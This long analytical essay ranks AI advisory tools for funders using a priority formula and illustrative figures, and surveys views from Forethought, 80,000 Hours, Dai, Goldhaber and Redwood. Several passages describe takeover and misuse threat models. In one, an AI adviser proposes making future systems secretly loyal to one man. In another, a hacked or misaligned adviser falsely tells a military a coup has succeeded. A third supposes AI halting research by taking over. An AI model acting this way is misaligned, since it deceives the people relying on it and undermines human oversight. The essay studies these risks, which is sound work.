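Developers can reduce dual-use risk by making groups of people better at strategy, instead of making AI systems better at acting alone. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a mediation tool for groups of 3 to 300 people. It would interview each member privately, map where they agree and disagree, propose next steps and revise them after complaints. It could help a company's board, safety staff and regulator reach a decision, but would be of little use to an AI that wanted to act without them.

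This works only as long as the skill stays in the tool. Building the mediator as software around an existing model doesn't make the model better at strategy. But if developers train the model to be a brilliant strategist and then give it a friendly interface, somebody can remove the interface and use the strategist directly. One commenter on Dai's proposal expects strategic skill to improve as AI improves in general, while advice that many parties can check and trust will need deliberate work. If so, tools for groups are more neglected as well as safer.

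Group tools carry their own risk, since groups can coordinate for bad ends. The same sketches warn that confidential coordination tools could help AI companies collude or a small group plot a coup. Moving from autonomous strategists to group tools therefore reduces the danger from misaligned AI but leaves much of the danger from human misuse.

### Mistakes, malice and a single owner

80,000 Hours expects these tools to do more good than harm, mainly because it thinks most harmful decisions come from error rather than malice. It argues that when governments start unnecessary wars or companies pollute rivers, the cause is usually a failure of fact-finding, prediction or negotiation. It adds that people will be more inclined to cooperate if they expect AI to make resources abundant.

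The example of pollution is less convincing than the example of war. A company may knowingly pollute a river because the harm falls on other people. It might learn from a better forecast that the fine will be smaller than the savings.

The argument also relies on many people having the tools. If only a few do, it matters less what most people are like. Those few may also be unusual, because a leader who demands exclusive access to an AI strategist is probably more likely than average to want power. *AI-Enabled Coups* suggests that many people would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity came up, so exclusive access could create the intention as well as the means. In one of its fictional scenarios, AI advice makes a man who starts out trying to prevent harm more dangerous. He heads a government AI project and fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into a weapon. His AI adviser,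 which nobody else can use, suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and he ends up ruling the country.

80,000 Hours acknowledges that these tools could enable a power grab, and wants key institutions to have them too. Its argument therefore supports spreading the tools widely more than building them regardless of who gets them.

### Wide access or restriction

Wide access limits the power of any one user but also gives the tool to more people who might misuse it. Suppose 2% of potential users would try to seize power with a strategy tool, and someone who is alone in having it would succeed half the time. All these figures are invented:

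| Who has the tool | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance that somebody seizes power |
|---|---|---|
| One user | 50% | 1% |
| Ten users who can block each other | 2% | 0.4% |
| Ten users who cannot block each other | 50% | 9.6% |

Sharing the tool with ten users reduces the danger only if it cuts the chance that an attempt succeeds to less than about a tenth of what it was. Whether sharing a tool reduces the danger therefore depends on whether it helps others stop its misuse. Sharing advice tools often does. An opposition party with a good policy tool can spot the hidden purpose of an amendment, and investigators can use forecasting tools against market cheats. According to attorneys cited in Villani (2026), *Prediction Market Regulators, Bad Actors In AI Arms Race*, regulators are starting to do the latter with effectively the same technology. Sharing a tool that designs weapons usually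 doesn't help, because having the design doesn't protect anyone from the weapon.

*AI-Enabled Coups* makes a similar distinction. It recommends sharing strategy, forecasting and persuasion skills with the public where possible, and keeping military skills within a few government bodies that oversee each other. Hacking skills would go first to the people who secure critical systems. Anthropic did something like this with its Claude Mythos model. According to *how should we update on ai enabled coups post mythos*, it gave privileged access for defensive work to selected partners, including Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase. Such partners can fix their software before attackers get a similar model. But a legislature can't prepare in this way for a president who gets better strategic advice, so its best protection is probably to have equally good advice.

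Other safeguards suit some domains better than others:

| Domain | Safeguard to try first | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Wide access | Rich users buy more computing power and get better forecasts |
| Governance policy analysis | Public audit of the tool's comparisons | Lobbyists use a private tool instead |
| Macrostrategy | Wide access, with several bodies reviewing the logs | A company keeps its best version to itself |
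| Moral philosophy | Public audit of how the tool argues with different people | The auditors find the same bad arguments convincing |
| Decision analysis | Narrow scope for civilian tools, restricted access for military ones | A general-purpose model does the same work |

Audits have to cover many sessions, because a single request for the weaknesses in a constitution could come from a student. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that reviewers look for patterns over time and compare them with each user's official duties. This reduces privacy, and people may hesitate to ask an adviser about sensitive decisions if several outside bodies can read the conversation. An audit of moral advice can reveal less about individuals. Testers could adapt the test for flattery and check, as Finnveden also suggests, whether the tool contradicts itself when it talks to users with different politics.

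Narrow scope is easy to get around. A forecasting tool that does not recommend plans may still estimate the chance that each of a thousand plans will succeed. Limiting how many questions users can ask about actions would help, but also make the tool less useful to the AI company, which needs answers about several release options.

Wide access does not help control a misaligned AI if everyone uses the same model. In another scenario from *AI-Enabled Coups*, most of a country's military relies on the same AI adviser. Plotters hack it and have it tell everyone at once that their coup has broad support and has already succeeded. A misaligned adviser could send the same message without being hacked. Armed forces and governments therefore need tools from several developers, preferably built on different models, and some officers who can still work without them.

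Restrictions may not last. If computing power becomes the main thing needed to build strong tools, as Forethought expects, withholding an advisory tool from the public would mainly affect people with little money. A complete ban on a dangerous skill has a different weakness, according to *AI-Enabled Coups*, because if one person gets around the ban, only that person has the skill.

A strategy tool that everybody eventually gets could still give its first user a decisive advantage. AI companies already use their models internally for months before releasing them, and a few months' lead will be worth more as AI progress speeds up. A funder could reduce this risk by requiring, as a condition of its grant, that the regulator, the legislature and the opposition parties get each new version on the same day as the company.

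## Combining the criteria into a ranking: a worked example

Applying all five criteria gives a funder five separate answers for each domain. One way to combine them into a ranking is to estimate how much catastrophic risk each possible project would remove per dollar. The figures in this example only illustrate how the calculation works, and a funder should replace them with their own estimates.

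### The priority formula

The score for a project is

(R × m × g × h × s − D) / C

where

- R, m and h are, as before, the risk at stake, the share of it due to misjudgement, and the chance that the people deciding will heed advice they know to be good;
- g is the chance that the tool is good enough and that people can tell it is;
- s is the share of the relevant decisions that fall in the months gained;
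- D is the expected harm, the catastrophic risk that the tool adds during those months;
- C is the cost.

Stakes enter through R, m and h, verifiability through g, dual-use risk through D, and timing and neglectedness together through s.

This example scores a $2 million project to develop a tool that compares laws for AI developers. The results are small, so risk is counted in chances per million. Passing a bad law instead of a good one adds 3 percentage points of risk, or 30,000 in a million. Misjudgement accounts for 30% of that, or 9,000. The tool has a 40% chance of being good and recognisably so, which reduces the figure to 3,600, and legislators have a 15% chance of heeding it, which reduces it to 540. The funding makes the tool available four months sooner. The decisions are spread evenly over five years, so one-fifteenth of them fall in those four months, which reduces the figure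 to 36. Subtracting 4 for expected harm leaves 32, and dividing by the cost gives a score of 16 in a million per $1 million.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Philanthropists have long used a shorter version of this calculation. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the foundation Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a formal version in late 2014. It has three ratios:

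- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar

Multiplying them cancels the middle terms and leaves good done per extra dollar.

In the policy example, the problem is the 9,000 in a million of risk that comes from misjudged laws, and the project solves 36/9,000 of it, or 0.4%. If funders already spend $10 million on such tools, another $2 million is a 20% increase. Importance is then 90 in a million for each 1% solved, tractability is 0.4/20 = 0.02, and neglectedness is 10% per $1 million:

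90 × 0.02 × 10 = 18

This is the project's benefit of 36 divided by its $2 million cost, before subtracting harm.

*Against neglectedness* objects that the middle terms are pointless because they cancel. If funders had already spent $20 million, neglectedness would halve, tractability would double, and the answer would still be 18. If nobody has spent anything, the percentage increase is infinite and tractability is undefined, which is a problem in a field as neglected as AI macrostrategy. The objection is correct about the algebra, and it is a reason to estimate months gained directly.

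Existing spending is still useful evidence for that estimate. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* argues that people take the best opportunities first, and that returns probably diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of resources solves about the same share of a problem. On that assumption, adding $2 million to a field with $1 million solves about 55 times as much of the problem as adding it to an otherwise similar field with $100 million. The guide adds that neglect is a good sign only when other people have bad reasons for it. If funders avoid AI moral philosophy because nobody can test it, they have quite a good reason, so its neglect is not a good sign.

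### Five projects in numbers

The inputs below are all guesses. The values of R, m and h come from the earlier estimates of stakes, and the months are the midpoints of the earlier ranges.

| Input | Forecasting | Policy analysis | Macrostrategy | Moral philosophy | Decision analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R (points) | 1: one model's release | 3: the law binds every developer | 5: concerns AI taking over AI research | 2: lasting treatment of digital minds | 1: one regulator's standard |
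| m | 40%: misuse is easy to underestimate | 30%: lobbying matters more | 50%: few people have studied the question | 60%: little is known about digital minds | 20%: most errors are in the inputs |
| g | 40%: good record, but on other questions | 40%: experts can check parts | 10%: no direct tests yet | 5%: no agreed test | 60%: calculations are easy to check |
| h | 30%: one body decides | 15%: legislators face other pressures | 5%: rivals have to act together | 5%: digital minds have no vote | 30%: one body decides |
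| s | 10%: 6 months, as traders don't build it | 6.7%: 4 months, as companies build part | 12.5%: 7.5 months, as hardly anyone pays | 10%: 6 months, if money helps at all | 3.3%: 2 months, as businesses pay |
| D (per million) | 8: helps a dangerous planner | 4: helps lobbyists | 10: helps people seize power | 4: may persuade people of errors | 2: may hurry military decisions |
| C | $2m: long-range tests | $2m: expert graders | $2m: scarce specialists | $1m: small team | $1m: adapts business software |

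The formula then gives this ranking:

| Domain | Benefit (per million) | Harm (per million) | Net (per million) | Score (net per $1m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 48 | 8 | 40 | 20 |
| Governance policy analysis | 36 | 4 | 32 | 16 |
| Decision analysis | 12 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Macrostrategy | 15.6 | 10 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Moral philosophy | 3 | 4 | −1 | −1 |

Forecasting leads partly because the table defines it narrowly, as only forecasts that look more than a year ahead or concern actions nobody may take. 80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to look better than a broad one. Suppose a $2 million project on forecasts up to a year ahead has a 90% chance of being recognisably good but gains only half a month. Its benefit would be 9 and its harm perhaps 1, for a score of 4. A funder who split the money evenly between the two kinds of forecasting would average 12,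 which is less than policy analysis scores. Narrowing macrostrategy to its most testable part could presumably raise its score in the same way.

### Changing one input at a time

The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), a general guide with some emphasis on public-sector decisions, advises analysts to change uncertain inputs one at a time to see which have the greatest effect. They can show the results in a tornado diagram, a bar chart with the most influential input at the top. Several plausible changes reorder this ranking:

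| Change | New score | New position |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting: chance of a recognisably good tool falls from 40% to 30% | 14 | Second |
| Policy analysis: months gained rise from 4 to 6 | 24 | First |
| Decision analysis: risk at stake doubles to 2 points | 22 | First |
| Macrostrategy: chance of being heeded rises from 5% to 10% | 10.6 | Third |
| Macrostrategy: share of decisions in the months gained rises from 12.5% to 50% | 26 | First |
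| Macrostrategy: expected harm doubles to 20 | −2.2 | Last |
| Moral philosophy: chance of a recognisably good tool rises from 5% to 40% | 20 | Tied for first |

(The extra months for policy analysis increase its harm as well as its benefit.)

Other changes do not affect the order. Doubling the risk at stake in moral philosophy raises its score to only 2, so it still ranks last. Halving every domain's chance of being heeded lowers all the scores but keeps their order. So a funder who is unsure whether leaders listen to AI at all can still compare the domains, though the total benefit might be too small to be worth the money.

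The macrostrategy figures deserve the most attention because the table assumes that decisions about letting AI take over AI research are spread evenly over five years. OpenAI wants an automated researcher by March 2028, so those decisions may be bunched together. Macrostrategy ties with forecasting if there is a 40% chance that the decision falls in the months gained. Someone who is confident about the date, and that a tool could arrive just before it, should rank macrostrategy near the top.

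Several inputs will be wrong at once. If each of the five multiplied factors could be off by a factor of two, the benefit could be off by a factor of up to 32. If the errors are independent, a typical combined error is still nearly fivefold, so a lead of 20 to 16 is too small to be meaningful.

80,000 Hours scores problems on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times the impact. It has reasonable confidence in a ranking only when the gap is at least four points, or a hundredfold. Forecasting's lead over macrostrategy is sevenfold, or 1.7 points. By that rule, the four domains with positive scores are too close to rank with reasonable confidence. The rule may be too strict here, since it comes from comparisons of very different global problems. But a funder with a good team ready to work on policy analysis shouldn't turn the team down because forecasting scores 4 more in this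 example.

### Adding and multiplying

Many organisations would instead score each domain out of ten on each criterion and take an average, perhaps giving some criteria more weight. That can produce a very different winner. Suppose people could hardly ever tell good macrostrategy advice from bad:

| Criterion | Policy analysis | Macrostrategy |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | 7 | 10 |
| Verifiability | 6 | 0.1 |
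| Timing | 6 | 9 |
| Safety from misuse | 6 | 3 |
| Neglectedness | 5 | 10 |
| Average | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Product | 7,560 | 270 |

Macrostrategy's high stakes and neglect can't make up for its near-zero verifiability, because even enormous stakes don't help if nobody can tell whether to follow the advice. Averaging the scores still ranks macrostrategy first, whereas multiplying them accounts for this problem and puts policy analysis ahead by a factor of 28.

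*Weighted factor models*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the problem with a choice of career. A weighted average ranks President of the United States as the best job for the essay's author, with a score of 8.00, even though the author isn't eligible and so scores zero for personal fit. The essay recommends the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and then takes a root, so the presidency scores zero. Anand's *Recasting Human Development Measures* (2018) recounts that the United Nations made the same switch for its Human Development Index in 2010. NYU DRI's *What the New HDI Tells Us about Africa* explains that the new formula makes an improvement count for more where a country has less to begin with.

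One way to decide whether to add or multiply scores is to ask how much an extra point on one criterion is worth. The Government Analysis Function warns that adding may be invalid if the answer depends on another criterion. An extra point of stakes is worth a lot if people can recognise good advice and almost nothing if they can't, so these criteria fail this test. Separate effects can be added. A tool can do harm even when its advice is useless, so the formula subtracts D instead of multiplying by a safety score.

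Tofallis, in *Add or Multiply?* (2014), gives another reason to multiply. Before adding criteria measured in different units, an analyst has to rescale them, and the choice of scale is subjective. In an example from *Your tools aren't perfect*, a joke charity with no evidence behind it, Ask Mosquitoes Politely to Stop, ranks first until the criteria are rescaled, when the charity that had been last takes its place. When criteria are multiplied, changing one criterion's units multiplies every option's score by the same number, so the order stays the same.

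*Unique Preference Aggregation in Design and Decision Making* (2026) argues instead that the only admissible method is a weighted sum of standardised scores, and that ordinary averages and geometric means often give inconsistent rankings. But that paper is about combining preferences. The factors in the priority formula are mostly probabilities and shares, each conditional on the ones before it, so multiplying them is correct regardless of anyone's preferences.

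A drawback of multiplying the scores is that one bad guess can decide the ranking. If macrostrategy's verifiability were 3 instead of 0.1, its product would be 8,100 and it would rank first, while its average would rise only from 6.4 to 7.0. Anyone who multiplies therefore needs to be most careful with the lowest scores.

Averages have a weakness too, which is that the ranking can depend on the choice of weights. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a supplement to the British Treasury's guidance, gives an example in which raising one criterion's weight from 50% to 60% and trimming two others swaps first and second place. The supplement also warns against weighting a criterion by how important it sounds. Safety matters to anyone buying a car, but it should hardly affect the choice if all the cars are about equally safe. Stakes should likewise have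 little effect on the ranking in this section's example. After allowing for the chance that nobody heeds it, good advice would remove 0.12 percentage points of risk in forecasting, 0.135 in policy analysis and 0.125 in macrostrategy. A funder who gives stakes half the weight "because extinction matters most" is therefore basing half the score on a criterion that barely separates the three.

British policy is to use this kind of scoring only to narrow down a long list, and then to compare costs and benefits directly. That seems sensible for a foundation too. It could use quick scores to cut fifty proposals to five, then do a full cost-benefit calculation for each of those.

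### Errors that change the ranking

amarcusdavis, in *The single-factor trap in philanthropy*, argues that funders who sort options by a single metric miss the best ones. Here the tempting metric is forecast accuracy. Suppose someone sees AI systems matching superforecasters and enters 90% as the chance of a recognisably good forecasting tool. Forecasting's score jumps from 20 to 50, and the comparison looks settled. But the evidence concerns short-range questions, while the row is about long-range and conditional ones. The way to catch this error is to put the questions on which someone tested the tool next to the questions the decision-maker will ask.

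Without g, and setting aside harm and cost, macrostrategy has the largest benefit, at 156 in a million, followed by forecasting at 120 and policy analysis at 90. So macrostrategy falls behind because of g alone, and a way of testing macrostrategy advice might be worth more than another forecasting tool.

Double counting is harder to see. The 5% chance that leaders heed macrostrategy advice should reflect how hard it is for rivals to act together. If it also reflects doubt about whether the advice is any good, the calculation penalises macrostrategy twice, because g already covers that doubt. If leaders had a 15% chance of heeding advice they knew to be good, macrostrategy would score 18.4 and rank second. To find such overlaps, a chooser can imagine one fact changing, such as experts agreeing on a test for macrostrategy, and check which columns they would revise. If they would revise both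 g and h, they have probably counted something twice.

Combining reviewers' estimates tends to hide small chances of severe harm. Macrostrategy's expected harm of 10 in a million could mean a 1-in-1,000 chance that the tool helps someone seize power, adding one percentage point of catastrophic risk. If nine out of ten reviewers don't think of this possibility and enter zero, the median estimate is zero. But if the true chance is 1 in 300, the expected harm is 33 in a million and the project's score is about −9. Reviewers should therefore record the worst plausible outcome and its probability separately, and the funder should talk to the worried reviewer before combining the estimates. A funder can also set a limit on severe harm and reject projects that exceed it before calculating scores, much as the Government Analysis Function suggests setting a minimum for each criterion.

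### Domains that depend on each other

The ranking so far treats the domains as competing options, but they depend on each other. Forethought describes three steps in dealing with a risk: identifying the challenge and a strategy for it, coordinating on the strategy, and carrying it out. Advice on coordination is worth little if the challenge or strategy was misidentified. Forethought's sketches of tools for strategic awareness also group forecasting with scenario planning. Finnveden expects a similar dependence within forecasting, with forecasts for the next year drawing on short-range forecasts of known reliability.

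A policy tool needs forecasts of how companies will respond to a law. Suppose a working forecasting tool would raise the policy tool's chance of being recognisably good from 40% to 65%. The forecasting tool has a 40% chance of working, so on average the policy tool's chance rises to 50% and its benefit from 36 to 45. Gaining those 9 extra units requires both projects. Together they have a net benefit of 81 for $4 million, compared with 72 if they were independent.

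Building the forecasting tool first would delay the policy team, and even a short delay matters when the months gained are few. If the team waits one month for the forecasts, it gains three months instead of four, and its benefit falls to about 34, less than it would have had without any forecasts. In this case the funder should pay for both at once and ask the forecasters to start with the questions that the policy team needs answered.

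In moral philosophy, it makes more sense to fund the work in stages, because funding a full tool straight away scores −1. Suppose the funder first spends $200,000 looking for a reliable way to tell good AI philosophy from bad, with a 10% chance of success, and funds the $1 million tool only if the search succeeds. Success would raise g to 40% and make the tool worth 20 in a million. The expected net benefit of this plan is 2 in a million and the expected cost is $300,000, for a score of about 7. This ignores the time the search takes. The gain comes from the value of information, applied this time to the funder's own decision.

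Moral philosophy can also be worth developing because it improves another tool. A decision analysis of a model's release depends on whose interests count when assessing harm. If a modest philosophy project set out the main positions clearly enough to raise the decision-analysis tool's chance of being recognisably good from 60% to 70%, it would add 2 in a million to that tool's score. Crediting this gain to the philosophy project would raise its own score from −1 to +1.

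The best mix also depends on the budget. With $5 million, the funder can pay for forecasting, policy analysis and decision analysis. With $3 million, the funder can't afford the next project on the list after funding forecasting, and does best by skipping to decision analysis, for a net benefit of 50. The Government Analysis Function notes that going down a list in order of value for money finds the best set only when the chosen projects use up the budget exactly.

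The best way for a funder to divide its money also depends on what others spend. Even if the field needs several kinds of work, one funder may do best to support only one of them. 80,000 Hours advises people working in a large group to think about how the whole group should divide its effort, and which way the current division should move. Suppose good advice on AI laws needs forecasting and policy analysis equally, so that its quality depends on total spending on one multiplied by total spending on the other. If others have spent $15 million on forecasting and $3 million on policy analysis, a funder with $4 million should put all of it into policy analysis. That gives 15 × 7 = 105, compared with 17 × 5 = 85 for an even split.

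## Why proponents rank the domains differently

To divide money by formula, a funder must first choose the inputs, and people who have thought about AI advice for years would choose very different ones. None of the proponents below ranks all five domains. They recommend a skill, a group of tools or a type of project, usually without numbers, so inferring the inputs behind a recommendation takes some guesswork.

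### The broad case for better understanding

Finnveden's 2024 essay for Forethought is the closest thing to a case for starting with forecasting. Finnveden's favourite technical projects include forecasting benchmarks and automatic question-writing, but Finnveden also favours training models on strategic analysis. The essay's category covers any AI that does a large amount of thinking on a flexible task, including policy analysis and working out how a threat might develop, but excludes a tool that automates one rigid type of literature review. Finnveden considers getting people to trust AI advice by the right amount no less important, and gives that work less space only because of how the essay came about.

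The recommendation depends on Finnveden's belief that most takeover risk comes from mistakes, which means m is high in the priority formula. Benchmarks raise g for every team working in a domain, and can do so for years because developers keep trying to beat them. Demonstrations to AI companies and governments raise h, even if a richer company later overtakes the team that built them. Outsiders who see the demonstrations might also realize that AI companies will soon know much more than everyone else, and demand more transparency.

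In 2024, Finnveden's main worry about starting such work inside AI companies was that the models might not be good enough to help. That worry no longer applies to short-range forecasting, so a funder who accepts Finnveden's reasons might spend less on demonstrating that AI can forecast and more on strategic analysis, where AI still has few demonstrated results.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's 2025 paper for Forethought lists different benefits for forecasting, collective epistemics and philosophy, without choosing between them. Forecasts could warn of new technologies, and rivals who trusted the same forecaster might come to expect the same things. Collective epistemics means tools such as fact-checkers that help a whole society work out which sources are reliable. AI philosophy could help humanity avoid moral errors that are catastrophic but hard to notice, and could keep a superintelligent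 AI from going wrong through poor philosophy.

The same paper suggests that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on AI applications now, and that more than half might do so by the time the applications are a big deal. It argues that this work can direct far more thinking than ordinary technical research, because AI will do much of the labour, and that many people can work on applications in parallel, whereas people in politics often compete for a few positions of influence. But the 30% includes people building tools against particular threats, such as pandemics, so it is not the share that Forethought would give to AI advice, let alone to any one domain.

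80,000 Hours is more cautious, although its guide draws extensively on Forethought's paper. It rates the area "sometimes recommended" and would like to see a few hundred particularly thoughtful and entrepreneurial people in it. That might match Forethought's 30% or be much lower, depending on how many people work on existential risk. With 1,000 people, 30% would be 300, and with 5,000, it would be 1,500. The guide also leaves out applications aimed at particular threats, so part of any gap comes from this difference in scope.

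The rest of the gap seems to be about how many people could do useful work in the field. 80,000 Hours points out that there are few job openings, that nobody is sure which projects will help, and that some could do harm. These doubts are mostly about whether an extra person would succeed, so the stakes could still be very high. 80,000 Hours also acknowledges that it may be underrating the area and that Forethought is more optimistic.

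Its three filters, for market neglect, dangerous capabilities and misuse, produce different results for the five domains than the worked example does. Short-range forecasting fails the market filter. Macrostrategy passes it easily but does badly on dangerous capabilities, because it relies on strategic planning. Moral philosophy also passes the market filter and has little to do with building technology, though its connection with persuasion is a worry.

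Moral philosophy came last in the worked example but looks fairly good here, because none of the three filters covers verifiability. 80,000 Hours partly makes up for this by calling tools for moral progress more speculative than fact-checkers and forecasters, but a funder who used only the filters would miss that advice on moral philosophy is hard to verify.

### Strategy before philosophy

Wei Dai's earlier plan was to make AI systems better at philosophy. Dai expected aligned systems to be willing to help people align the next generation but too bad at philosophy to do it well. In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (early 2026), Dai conceded that making AI good at philosophy may be too hard and suggested improving its strategic competence instead, meaning its skill at high-level strategy rather than at concrete tasks. Like philosophy, strategy lacks feedback, but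 people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is, and models can build up to it from smaller-scale strategy, which is easier to train.

Dai has also made a tentative direct comparison of strategic and philosophical competence. Someone considering a grant programme in this area assumed that Dai's first choice was a pause in AI development, and asked what Dai would do with $1 billion of AI labour if no pause came. Dai answered that people are terrible at strategy as well as at philosophy, so good strategic advice would help a lot, and strategic competence might matter more than philosophical competence. Dai also warned about misuse and about how to verify the AI's recommendations, and added that the people in charge might not think to ask the right questions or might not trust the answers.

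In the same exchange, the questioner asked the philosopher William MacAskill to choose among three positions. The most trusting would leave questions about what to do with the universe entirely to AI, partly on the grounds that today's Claude reasons better about philosophy than the American president. The questioner wrote all three positions, so that remark is not evidence of MacAskill's views. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, MacAskill does say that ChatGPT Pro has helped him enormously with formal philosophy, including mathematics beyond his own training. That claim is much narrower and concerns a tool whose user can check much of its work.

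Dai hopes that AI systems with good strategic judgement will help people arrange a worldwide pause. Other writers have proposed that AI systems refuse to do AI research, but Dai sees two problems with that. A system with poor strategic judgement may see no reason to refuse, just as many human researchers don't. Companies could also probably train systems not to refuse, since refusal is a form of disobedience. Advice leaves the decision with people, so a company has less obvious grounds for suppressing it.

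Commenters on Dai's post found weaknesses in this plan too. One feared that companies would successfully train models to underrate the risks of making AI more capable. Such a model would give bad advice without disobeying. Another argued that plenty of people already understand that building superintelligence right now is a bad idea, but they lack the power to coordinate the world. On this view, AI systems would make a difference through their influence, and in most futures where they stop the research, they do so by taking over. A third suspected that an AI could improve itself a great deal in ways that are reasonably safe for the AI, in which case it might see no reason to stop.

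One commenter was more hopeful that an impartial system could find cooperative strategies to recommend to everyone. That would answer part of the coordination objection, but only if such strategies exist, and the commenter wasn't sure they do.

Several replies also expected strategic skill to improve anyway as models get better. If they are right, extra effort would not speed up that improvement by many months, and Dai's proposal would score poorly on neglectedness. Dai thinks companies will work on the strategy needed for concrete tasks and neglect strategy at the highest level. Researchers could test this by comparing successive models on both kinds of strategy.

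Because the proposal could backfire with misaligned systems, Dai offers it to people who are relatively confident that AI systems near human level are aligned. Suppose better strategic skill would lower catastrophic risk by 2 percentage points if those systems are aligned and raise it by 6 points if they aren't. (Both figures are invented.) Let p be the chance that they are aligned. The work reduces risk on average only if

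2p > 6(1 − p),

that is, only if p is above 75%. Someone who puts p at 90% expects to remove 1.2 points of risk, and someone who puts it at 60% expects to add 1.2 points. Two funders who agree about everything else could therefore rank macrostrategy first and last.

### Advisers that might warn against an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion would be uncontrolled if people could not steer or stop AI systems that were rapidly improving AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI that can build itself could bring enormous benefits, but warns that full self-improvement might make humans more likely to lose control.

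In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber argues that good AI advisers could help the world avoid this if three conditions hold. People have to turn to AI advisers. The advisers have to deserve that trust because they use reliable methods for finding out what is true. They also have to share enough of those methods that people and other advisers can trust their reasoning. Such advisers would warn against an intelligence explosion if, and only if, it was dangerous.

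Goldhaber describes two ways the warning could lead to action. In one, most people have such an adviser and know that everyone else does. They can then predict that others will reach similar conclusions, so opposition that people might have kept to themselves becomes public and overwhelming. In the other, governments are in a standoff, each with reason to sabotage the others' AI projects to stop them from gaining a decisive lead. Good advice would help every government understand the standoff and the consequences of its own moves, much as nuclear rivals have to understand deterrence for it to work. It could also suggest hardware and institutions for checking that everyone keeps an agreement.

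In both cases the advice has to correct one leader's mistake and also show each party what the others believe. Goldhaber is thus more optimistic than most about advice where incentives are the problem, which favours policy analysis and macrostrategy. Forecasting would contribute estimates of the danger, but a forecast that only one country trusts wouldn't produce shared understanding.

Goldhaber insists that nobody should build advisers to promote a pause, and doesn't claim that wise advisers would necessarily recommend one. If developers chose the advisers' conclusion in advance, the advisers would lose the trust that made them useful. A funder who supports this work mainly to get a pause should therefore be prepared for the advisers to disagree.

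Goldhaber admits that the plan could fail in many ways. Advisers might flatter users with convincing versions of what they already believe. AI companies have a strong incentive to tilt the advice away from concern about catastrophe. Many developers will claim that their AI is truthful, and buyers may be unable to tell which claims are true. Trustworthy advisers may also take longer to build than merely clever ones. Goldhaber, who was among those who told Dai that strategic skill would improve anyway, would put the effort into auditing and institutions instead. Goldhaber and Dai could therefore agree about what the world needs and still fund different projects.

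### Survival and the value of what follows

People who would develop moral philosophy advice early usually believe that survival alone guarantees very little. On Forethought's podcast, Adelstein calls permanently fixing today's human values a cosmic-scale catastrophe, and considers not steering toward any particular future barely better. Writing as Bentham's Bulldog, he argues that most of the future's possible value depends on getting several very hard philosophical questions right, and that even AI systems somewhat better than the best human philosophers would probably miss most of that value.

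A short calculation shows why this changes the ranking. Let S be the chance that humanity survives, and V the share of the best achievable future that it gets if it does. The expected value of the future is S × V. Raising S by one percentage point adds V points of value divided by 100, and raising V by one point adds S divided by 100. With invented figures:

| | Chance of survival (S) | Share of value if we survive (V) | Gain from one more point of S | Gain from one more point of V |
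|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects people to survive but choose badly | 80% | 10% | 0.1 points | 0.8 points |
| Expects survivors to choose well | 50% | 90% | 0.9 points | 0.5 points |

If both are equally easy, the first person gets eight times as much from improving the future as from making survival more likely, while the second person puts survival first. They can rank the two differently even though they want the same thing, and even if they care equally about extinction.

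Bentham's Bulldog also expects AI philosophy to advance quickly once it is good enough, because philosophers don't have to wait for experiments. Dai has raised a similar possibility for strategy. This potential for fast progress suggests that a capable AI philosopher could be useful even if it arrived only a few months before an important decision. It gives little reason to expect one soon, because working faster doesn't help an AI that is taking the wrong approach.

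Carlsmith agrees that a good future probably depends on questions such as which beings matter morally, but denies that people have to answer them now, or even know how they eventually will. Carlsmith argues that people make philosophical mistakes all the time without catastrophe, and that a mistake is an existential problem only if it sets people permanently on the wrong course. Carlsmith would therefore focus first on AI systems that follow instructions and don't go rogue, and then use those systems to help with the harder philosophy.

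Work on manipulation can't be postponed, so a funder who agrees with Carlsmith might pay for it now and leave most of moral philosophy for later. An AI that helps people with research will probably be able to manipulate them too, and the line between persuasion and manipulation is unclear outside obvious cases such as brainwashing. Every other advisory tool also needs this work.

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Dai objects that if philosophical skill lags behind, it might be too late to stop by the time anyone turns to the harder philosophy. Dai also sees no acceptable answer to the question of whose philosophy the systems should learn. Teaching them a single tradition would impose it on everybody, while teaching them all the world's traditions would reproduce many that must be mistaken, because they contradict each other. Carlsmith treats this as part of the general question of whose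 wishes an AI should follow, and leaves it open. The dispute is about whether people will still be able to correct the AI's philosophy later.

### Safety work or a pause instead

Some people would spend the money elsewhere. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, discusses handing nearly all safety work and strategic decisions to AI systems only slightly above the minimum ability needed for the job. Redwood hopes that if the first systems are good enough, they will make their successors better aligned and wiser, and those will do the same. It tentatively estimates a better than 90% chance that systems with a good start could manage the risks with a lead of about a month. This estimate doesn't account for the chance of a bad start.

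Redwood's plan has more in common with AI advice than it seems, because the AI systems would have to anticipate safety problems and make sound strategic choices where feedback is poor, which is largely macrostrategy. The plan needs much less moral philosophy, since people stay in charge of long-run decisions about values. People could also handle strategy themselves for a while if the AI was bad at it but trustworthy in other ways. Redwood would much rather gain time than hand over to AI in a rush, and its plan is partly for the case where nobody manages to gain that time.

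*We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (2026) is more pessimistic. It lists eight problems that could remain even if AI systems do what their developers want, including misuse, the welfare of AI systems and moral error, and says the list is incomplete. Comparable philosophical problems have made depressingly little progress in 300 years, so it doesn't expect much in the next ten. Failing at just one of the eight could be catastrophic. If each had an independent 80% chance of being solved in time, which seems generous, the chance of solving all eight would be

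0.8⁸ ≈ 17%.

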